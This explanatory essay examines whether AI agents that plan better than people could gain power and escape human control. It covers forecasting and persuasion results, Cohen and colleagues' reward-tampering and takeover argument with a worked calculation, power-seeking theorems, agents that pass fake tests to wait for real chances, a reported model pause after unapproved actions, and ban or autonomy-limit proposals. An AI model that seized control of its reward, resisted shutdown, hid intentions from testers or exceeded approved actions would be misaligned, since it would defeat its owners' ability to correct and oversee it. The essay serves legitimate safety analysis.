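The average head of a large company scores better than about 80% of men, but worse than the average doctor. This is weak evidence about AI. Experience, contacts and ambition also decide who becomes a chief executive, so high scores could help in the job even if the highest scorers don't take it. Scores also rise steadily with the size of the company, as one would expect if ability mattered more when more was at stake. And the human range is too narrow to show how well a planner that compares thousands of plans would do.

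The results from AI agents support Barak and Edelman better. In 2026, OpenAI's agents still struggled to plan experiments, even as they quickly got better at carrying out research tasks. The agents that had six days to write an AI paper failed mainly on strategy. But Barak and Edelman's premises about training hold up less well now. Reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games in 2022, but by July 2026 OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model for very long runs.

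### Whether skill improves coarse forecasts

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy challenged the main premise in an exchange collected in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*. Barak holds there that a fairly simple rule already captures the predictable part of the future and the rest is noise in the long run. Complicated rules also tend to be more sensitive to noise.

Kosoy answers that the world contains processes at many speeds, and that the state a fast process settles into affects the slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slow process it wants to influence and work back to what it should do today. For example, the kitchen equipment company's reputation among hotels changes over years, but it depends on how quickly the company usually settles complaints, which the agent can start to improve this week. So both sides agree that coarse long-range predictions are possible,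 but disagree about whether a more capable planner would make better ones.

Better long-range planning would probably give more power in some subjects than in others. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of geopolitical forecasting, describes a debate about predictability in which each side can find topics that seem to prove it right, because some parts of world politics are predictable and others aren't. A planner free to choose its goals could concentrate on the predictable parts, but an agent told to make one particular company profitable has less choice.

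### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think that power, the ability to change one's environment, is the important quantity and that people have always gained it through tools. Modern humans, for example, can alter the climate with much the same brains as their distant ancestors had. Because they regard AI as another such tool, they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

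In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed is decisive, but think few real tasks are like that. At many other tasks, they expect trained people to be close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody could predict. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

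The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but narrowly. The best bots tied with Metaculus's professional forecasters in summer 2026. The tie could mean that both groups have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, or that the bots, which were 20 points behind about a year earlier, are on their way past the professionals. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, describes both predictions as false or soon to be false, but its claim that the forecasting prediction will soon fail is a guess.

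Market prices are a harder standard than individual forecasters. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. On questions where they were shown a market price, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Some AI developers have still made money in such markets. The Hindustan Times reports that the AI company FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September 2026, and that a developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The larger gain was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck may explain much of it.

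Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates how much better forecasts could get. It responds to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film takings. Alexander argues that sports leagues deliberately keep games uncertain, for example by capping salaries. On Metaculus's questions, professionals beat a simple baseline by about three times the markets' margin in sport.

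Alexander guesses, partly by analogy with chess, that when a good market gives a 50% chance to an event that happens, the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average. Reeves objects in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that Alexander extrapolates too quickly from recent progress. Even by Alexander's figures, the best possible AI would still be uncertain about most events that a good market leaves uncertain.

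The evidence on persuasion is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

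The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from supplying more information faster, in a field where Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed mattered little. But the pair's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing an opinion, and they often give to charity willingly. A fairer test would be whether an AI can persuade a supplier to sign a contract that loses the supplier money.

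In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI and society affect each other, so a failed prediction about persuasion wouldn't refute it. But it would weaken their case for expecting people to keep control, which they say is easier to make if worries about superhuman persuasion are unfounded.

### Planning for several futures

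A planner can also do well without knowing which future it will face. Suppose demand for kitchen equipment is equally likely to boom or slump. The company can sign a five-year lease on a large warehouse now. Or it can keep its small warehouse and pay $20,000 for the right to rent more space later, at a higher price:

| | Boom | Slump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the lease now | $300,000 | −$200,000 | $50,000 |
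| Pay for the option | $220,000 | −$20,000 | $100,000 |
| Perfect forecast (lease only before a boom) | $300,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

The option earns two-thirds as much as a perfect forecast would, and the agent only has to recognise a boom once it has started. Spare cash, loyal suppliers and a good credit record are useful for the same reason. An agent that gathered such resources and replanned often could gain power in a world it couldn't predict. This counts against any argument that unpredictability alone keeps AI weak.

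Much of this is consistent with Barak and Edelman's position, however. Every manager has heard the advice to keep cash in reserve, and following it doesn't require superhuman skill. The AI would gain more than other planners only if it priced options better or reacted sooner. Those are short-term skills, and a human chief executive with AI advisers could have them too. Options also cost money, and the price rises when competitors want the same warehouse.

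### A small edge over many decisions

Even a slight advantage can become large if it compounds. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) notes that someone whose forecasts are consistently a few percent better than most people's can make billions on stock markets.

Suppose the agent makes slightly better decisions than a competitor, so that its company's capital grows by 0.5% a month relative to the competitor's. After n months, the ratio between the two companies has grown by a factor of 1.005ⁿ. Now suppose that the competitor copies what works and hires similar AI, so that the monthly edge halves every year:

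| | Lead if the edge lasts | Lead if the edge halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 20% | 11% |
| After 10 years | 82% | 13% |
| After 30 years | 502% | 13% |

If its competitor adapts, the agent gains most of its lead in the first three years and almost nothing after that. It can match the results in the middle column only by finding new advantages as fast as its competitor copies the old ones. The middle column also assumes that the company can keep reinvesting at the same rate, but a company that already sells most of the country's mixers can't keep growing by selling more of them.

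Prediction markets may already be moving towards the right-hand column. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate them soon, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Private investors without expensive AI might then be unable to profit. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts. If they all have similar systems, none will have much of an edge over the others, but they may all have an edge over everyone else.

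### Whether people follow good advice

Barak and Edelman's AI-advised company can match an AI-run one only if its managers use the advice. Suppose its AI adviser could provide the whole 0.5% monthly edge, but the managers notice 80% of its useful suggestions, trust 70% of those, and act in time on 90% of the ones they trust. They would then use about half of its useful suggestions (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). An AI-run competitor that used all of them would keep an edge of about 0.25% a month, which compounds to a 35% lead after ten years.

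The managers would also reject some bad advice, and avoiding it can help more than missing good advice hurts. A human approving each sale in Project Vend might have stopped Claude from selling metal cubes below cost. Human review therefore helps while AI makes mistakes that people can catch, but does more harm than good if those mistakes become rare.

A 2024 study cited by *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) found that help from language models made human forecasters 23% more accurate. The more important question now is whether people improve an AI's forecasts. *Telling the Future* reports that AI can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour, and asks how much human supervision such systems still need. In chess, teams of people and computers beat computers alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since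 AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing.

Their partial answer is that checking an idea is easier than finding it. Physicists needed generations to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. An AI adviser could likewise explain a plan that no manager would have thought of. Explanations work well for checking proofs and bridge designs, but an explanation of a three-year business plan still rests on predictions that the managers can't check until the results arrive.

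Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually fails. The person either approves decisions without properly checking them or loses business to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which let an AI work quickly within limits. A company managed this way would be closer to Barak and Edelman's AI-run firm than to their AI-advised one, and its safety would depend on whether the limits held.

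### Competitors, resources and secrecy

Sceptics also argue that a planner would meet obstacles however well it planned. An agent that corners the supply of mixers gives other manufacturers a reason to make more, and may attract the attention of a competition regulator. A shortage of data, chips or money limits an AI as it limits anyone else.

Taking control of a country would require much more than running a profitable company. Barak and Edelman mention starting many companies to raise funds, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without detection. If a secret plan needed 100 such steps, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that nobody would notice any of them would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. People could also use AI to make software more secure, which would block some of the steps. Kosoy replies that specifying exactly what a large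 program should do takes colossal effort, and that a proof about the software doesn't rule out an attack through the hardware.

Secrecy matters less if people hand over power willingly. If the agent makes the kitchen equipment company profitable, the owners may let it sign larger contracts and then run a second company, and the agent wouldn't need to hide any of this. Detection protects people only if they recognise the danger, and rising profits don't look dangerous. The sceptics' argument is therefore more convincing when an AI would have to seize power than when people would give it power because it does its job well.

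### Tests that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to run Barak and Edelman's thought experiment with pairs of similar companies, giving both companies in each pair the same AI model and capital. The AI would make the decisions in one company and advise a human chief executive in the other. If luck moves each company's monthly growth by about five percentage points, a single pair would have to run for about 67 years to detect a 0.5-point edge in monthly growth. A hundred independent pairs could detect it in eight months but would need to run for several years to show whether it lasted.

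If the AI-run companies' lead grew year after year, that would count strongly against Barak and Edelman, especially if the lead came from strategies that the human chief executives had seen and rejected. If the AI-run companies were only faster at buying stock and answering customers, and the human-run companies caught up once they automated the same work, the sceptics would look right.

Forecasting contests could provide an earlier test of Barak and Edelman's argument, which implies that any lead AI gains over people should shrink as questions reach further into the future. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026 to replace a human baseline from 2024. To test the argument, forecasters would also have to answer questions about 2029 and 2031, which could not be scored until then.

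## Why planners that outdo people could escape human control

Even if better long-range planning does bring power, which the sceptics doubt, the agent running the kitchen equipment company would still need a reason to use that power against its owners. Cohen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning provides one. The people who give an agent its reward can also withhold it, so an agent that seeks as much reward as possible gains by making sure they can't.

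### The argument step by step

Michael Cohen gave a short version in the 2024 podcast interview with Jakub Kraus. Advanced RL agents will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and truly maximising it means removing anything that threatens it. For the company, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward over the long run.
2. The owners can stop the reward, for example by shutting the agent down.
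3. If the agent controlled the scoring and the computers it runs on, it could set its reward to the maximum and keep it there.
4. Taking control has a cost now and a benefit later, so it becomes more worthwhile as the horizon lengthens.
5. A capable enough agent could succeed.

The fourth step can be put in numbers. Suppose the agent earns one point each working day, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that the owners stop its reward for good. Taking control would occupy the agent for 50 days, in which it earns nothing. After that it would earn a point a day for ever. With discount factor γ, the expected totals are

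if it cooperates: 1 / (1 − 0.999γ)

if it takes control: γ⁵⁰ / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (working days) | Cooperate | Take control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.05 | never worthwhile |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 61 | never worthwhile |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 951 | 53% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 9,950 | 9% |

The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.996, a horizon of roughly one working year. The last column assumes that a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing. Under that assumption, an agent with a longer horizon would accept worse odds of success. If the owners could never stop the reward, taking control would only waste 50 days.

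Cohen doesn't expect such an agent to stop once it has control, because some risk of interruption always remains. At γ = 0.9999, cutting the daily risk from 0.001% to 0.0001% raises the expected total from 9,091 points to 9,901, and a further cut would add a little more. An agent that already gets the maximum reward has no better use for spare energy and materials than reducing that risk further. The University of Oxford's summary of Cohen's earlier work describes how the agent could then outcompete people for energy until they have none left to grow food.

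Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents that receive no reward. An agent that aims for a profitable company in three years can't succeed if the owners switch it off in the twentieth month.

### Why an agent might aim at the reward itself

Even if the owners reward the agent for running the company well, it might learn to do something else, as *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains.

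Suppose the owners type a score into a computer every Friday. From what it has seen, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on how well the company is doing or on the number that reaches its memory. These two hypotheses make different predictions only when someone changes the number without improving the company. If the agent tries this once, its reward goes up, as the second hypothesis predicts. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because every reward the agent observes arrives as a number.

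The paper's conclusion, that such an agent would probably seize control of its reward with catastrophic results, needs six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
- It weighs the value of learning something against the cost, and acts accordingly.
- It doesn't dismiss the second hypothesis in advance.
- Testing one hypothesis against the other costs it little.
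- If nobody can find a theoretical reason why a feat is impossible, an agent with enough ways to act can probably achieve it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest it is possible to win.

Cohen told Kraus that this argument covers one class of agents and doesn't predict which agents people will build. The third assumption depends on what the agent has experienced. A program that has only seen chessboards may never consider tampering with its score, because it would need a much more complicated theory to represent the computer that stores the score than to represent chess. An agent running a company, however, has to understand computers and owners to do its job.

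The second assumption fails for some designs. Cohen has worked on pessimistic agents, which judge each action by its worst case across the hypotheses they find plausible. If one of those hypotheses is that only the company's real condition counts, such an agent sees no value in tampering.

Critics also doubt that training with reward produces an agent that aims at reward. A monk may believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what the monk cares about. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Alexander Turner, who has proved theorems about power-seeking, makes a similar point about trained policies. Cohen answers that an agent that actively looks for whatever brings reward will do better in a complicated world, so successful agents will tend to do this.

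That answer is persuasive for an agent that must keep working out new scoring rules. It is less persuasive for an agent that always faces the same rule, because one that cared only about the company would earn the same reward in training. But even an agent that cared only about the company might resist the owners if it expected them to retrain it to care about something else.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

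Cohen's argument starts from one goal, reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead asked what the best policy looks like across many possible goals. They define an agent's power in a situation s as its average ability to achieve those goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

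Suppose every situation has a random reward between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one situation forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two situations has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among nine has a power of 9/10.

The theorems take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging them among the situations, so the rewards don't have to be random. For example, if an agent can end up shut down or in one of three other final situations, and the four rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible arrangements. With 999 other final situations and all rewards different, shutdown would be best in only one arrangement in 1,000.

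In this sense, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future does best to avoid shutdown under most goals. In Pac-Man, for example, it is best not to die immediately under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. This also depends on the horizon, because options further ahead make no difference when the discount factor γ is 0.

These results answer the objection that worries about power-seeking project human drives onto machines. However, the proofs cover only exactly optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and a trained model running a company would not meet those conditions. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at others' expense. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the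 theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* still leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a bad outcome.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because other values count against robbery. In the theorems, power means being well placed to reach one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save whales would seek power too.

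Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on counting situations by replacing the single shutdown situation with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe just by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting situations equally, then the number of situations is a poor guide to what agents will do.

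A third objection is that training doesn't pick goals by rearranging rewards at random. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference merely by luck, and adding more crimes to the list of possible actions doesn't make that person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly concede this by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

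The second and third objections are strong reasons not to read "most goals" as "most trained models". Thorstad's case that training will produce good goals is weaker. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, said it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a direct question is little evidence of what an agent will do 100,000 actions into a job. The objections to counting goals also don't affect Cohen's argument, which depends instead on whether a trained agent really maximises reward.

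### Whether skill at long tasks brings long-term goals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks an agent is very unlikely to learn to do long tasks without acquiring any goal of its own. In a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition doesn't require the AI to have feelings. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

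Long real-world tasks are full of surprises. Suppose an agent is running a company, and a supplier fails, then a hotel cancels, then a shipment arrives broken. If each setback sent the agent after a different target, the company would never become profitable. An agent that succeeds must keep returning to the same target, so Soares considers being skilled at long tasks nearly the same thing as wanting. If the owners try to shut such an agent down, they become another obstacle to reaching its target.

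Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they ended up wanting food, warmth and admiration, and later invented birth control.

Critics replied that a system can be good at answering "what would achieve X?" without wanting X. Its owners could ask which action would most increase profits, then which would most reduce waste, and get a good answer to each. The owners control what the system works towards by changing the question, whereas arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on the assumption that people can't control or test its aims.

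Defenders of Soares's view answer that nobody can write out a complete plan in advance. If each of 36 months could turn out in ten ways, a full plan would need instructions for 10³⁶ histories, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Critics respond that the owners can simply ask again each month.

This works if the persistence stays with the owners. In practice, a harness would send the model the question 200 times a day, and the whole system would pursue profit until somebody changed the prompt. Also, even if the model wants nothing, an accurate answer to "what would most increase profits over three years?" might be to stop the owners from interfering. The owners would have to recognise and reject that answer.

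Training offers another way to separate skill at long-term planning from the desire for a distant result. People could review an agent's actions every hour and rate how well each seems to serve a six-month objective. The agent would then learn to take actions that people judge sensible, and might never seek the distant result itself. It is unclear whether this agent would plan as well as one trained on actual results, because reviewers can reward only strategies whose merits they can see.

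A later review of Soares's essay lists three ways a capable long-term agent might still be safe. The agent could want to act with integrity strongly enough to override its other aims. It could have learned its aim in a form that never makes betrayal look attractive. Or people could stay involved and never build an agent that pursues distant goals by itself.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a long-running model after it took actions nobody had approved. The model kept pursuing its tasks past obstacles that made earlier models give up, which supports part of Soares's claim. But the tasks came from its users and instructions. The disclosure doesn't show that the model had any aim that outlasted a task, or that it tried to secure its reward or keep itself running.

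So the evidence supports a link between long tasks and persistence, but not between long tasks and lasting goals. An agent that works persistently for a week and then stops caring is much easier to control than one with lasting goals, but the difference shrinks as tasks get longer. If an agent cares about a three-year task until it is finished, its owners could interfere with it at any point in those three years.

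### Agents that imitate people or look only a short way ahead

Cohen prefers agents without long-term goals. An agent that counts only this week's reward has nothing to gain from a takeover that needs 50 days. His sealed room enforces this limit strictly, because each episode ends before the door opens. Cohen grants that such an agent would be inconvenient for work that needs constant contact with the economy. For example, it could advise the kitchen equipment company's owners but couldn't answer customers all day.

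He is more hopeful about imitation. A stronger imitator resembles people more closely, so a group of imitators supervising one another would be much like an organisation of people. He thinks the same arrangement would fail with RL agents. One proposal is a chain of oversight that starts with people, in which each agent oversees a slightly stronger one. But once one agent in the chain can escape human control, it can offer the overseers more reward than people can, just for not intervening.

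An agent that copies managers inherits their limits as planners. Cohen also accepts that further training might redirect an imitator's hidden abilities towards another objective. In any case, few current agents are pure imitators.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also discuss a compromise called quantilisation. The agent takes the actions a person might choose, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the best few percent. If it picks from the best 1%, it is at most 100 times as likely as the person to take any particular action. If a person would do something disastrous once in a billion actions, the agent would do it at most once in ten million, a risk of up to 1.5% over the company's 150,000 actions. The protection weakens on longer jobs, and also if developers have the agent pick from a smaller share to get better plans.

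### The testing dilemma

Before trusting an agent, a company would want to test whether it would take control if it could. Testers would have to give the agent a real opportunity to find out, and a capable agent might succeed. If they give it a fake opportunity instead, the agent may notice. It then has a reason to behave well, because passing the test is how it gets a real opportunity later.

Suppose the owners think there is a 10% chance that their agent would take control if it could. They run fake opportunities, and such an agent gives itself away whenever it fails to recognise one. If it passes every test, the remaining chance that it is dangerous is:

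| Share of tests it recognises | After 10 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Testing works very well on agents that are easy to fool, but it doesn't work at all if an agent is never fooled. The table also treats the tests as independent, but an agent that recognises one fake opportunity will probably recognise others like it. Cohen expects that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that a test works on the best agents of the day, and that none of those papers would be relevant to the first agent that recognises the test as fake.

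A compromise would be to offer real opportunities with small stakes, such as access to a minor bank account. This would catch an impatient agent, but a long-term planner loses little by waiting for a better chance, so the agents with the longest horizons would be the hardest to catch. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date by which it expects to be in use.

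The dilemma applies to tests of behaviour. Researchers have read plans from inside Sokoban and chess networks before the networks acted on them, and a similar method might expose a plan to take control. But the method would have to work on far larger models, and researchers would have to show that a capable agent couldn't hide its plans from it.

OpenAI's experience is a milder case. Its tests missed the unwanted behaviour, which it found during limited, monitored use. The company says the tests didn't match the conditions of long-running use, which is a different problem from a model pretending to be safe. OpenAI could also pause the model and build better tests, whereas under the dilemma, developers wouldn't have that option with an agent able to resist.

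### Banning the most capable planners

Because they don't trust tests, Cohen and colleagues want governments to back their proposed ban on sufficiently capable LTPAs with strict controls on the resources needed to build them. In the interview with Kraus, Cohen said regulators might list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce them. Pure imitators and systems below that level would be exempt. Governments could extend the rules abroad through treaties or export controls, and relax them once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

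Cohen accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless systems, because nobody can yet define precisely which systems are dangerous. Because the definition uses the word "designed", developers of general-purpose models could avoid the ban even if a customer gave one of those models a three-year goal.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Osogami points out that many agents get much of their planning ability from computation they do while working, which a limit on training wouldn't cover. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit. If they triple the efficiency of training each year, as they roughly did in the years after Cotra's forecast, an agent that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a hundredth of that in a little over four years.

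Thorstad objects to the grounds for such laws, arguing that strong measures against extinction need an equally strong argument. People who accept Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range planning would agree. Cohen replies that many sceptical academics dismiss the subject as speculation without saying which premise is wrong. Both complaints have some force. Thorstad does identify premises that lack support, but a government that waited for evidence from a successful takeover would be too late to prevent it.

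### Limiting how long an agent works alone

Osogami proposes regulating how long an agent can act on its own, whatever its design. In the simplest version, regulators allow T consecutive actions if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk. Osogami reasons that developers can screen out single harmful actions, and that combining a few actions adds little risk, but that nobody can guarantee the safety of thousands or millions of optimised ones. An agent's actions are also easy to record, unlike the state of the world.

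With a limit of 1,000 actions, the company's agent would need a person's approval once every working week, or 150 times in three years, which might be bearable. The approvals would help only if the person could spot a dangerous plan in a week of ordinary emails and orders. The agent could also continue the same plan after each approval by reading its own notes.

Extending the limit one action at a time could also let small risks add up. If each extension adds at most a one-in-a-million risk, which is too small to measure, the total could reach 15% by 150,000 actions. Experience with one model also may not apply to its successor, which could do more with the same 1,000 actions or behave well until the limit was high enough for it to escape human control.

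The number of actions an agent takes is only a rough guide to danger. The MAKER system made a million harmless moves to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, while a single action can delete a company's customer records. Osogami partly accounts for this by treating a sequence of actions as low-risk if it closely resembles one that experience has shown to be safe. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph instead propose measuring and limiting agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence.

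### The law in late 2026

The ban on LTPAs was still a proposal in late 2026. The EU's AI Act uses computing power as a criterion, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, but to impose extra duties rather than a ban. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", regardless of how far ahead it plans, and the provider must then meet requirements such as supplying technical documentation. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

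In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order also relied on training computation, but President Trump repealed it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for catastrophes such as cyberattacks causing half a billion dollars of damage. The governor vetoed the bill, which Cohen said hardly dealt with loss of control. A narrower California law followed in 2025, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. IFP, an American think tank, has asked Congress for rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers when companies use AI to automate AI research. Such rules would give governments more information about advanced planners but would still let companies build them.
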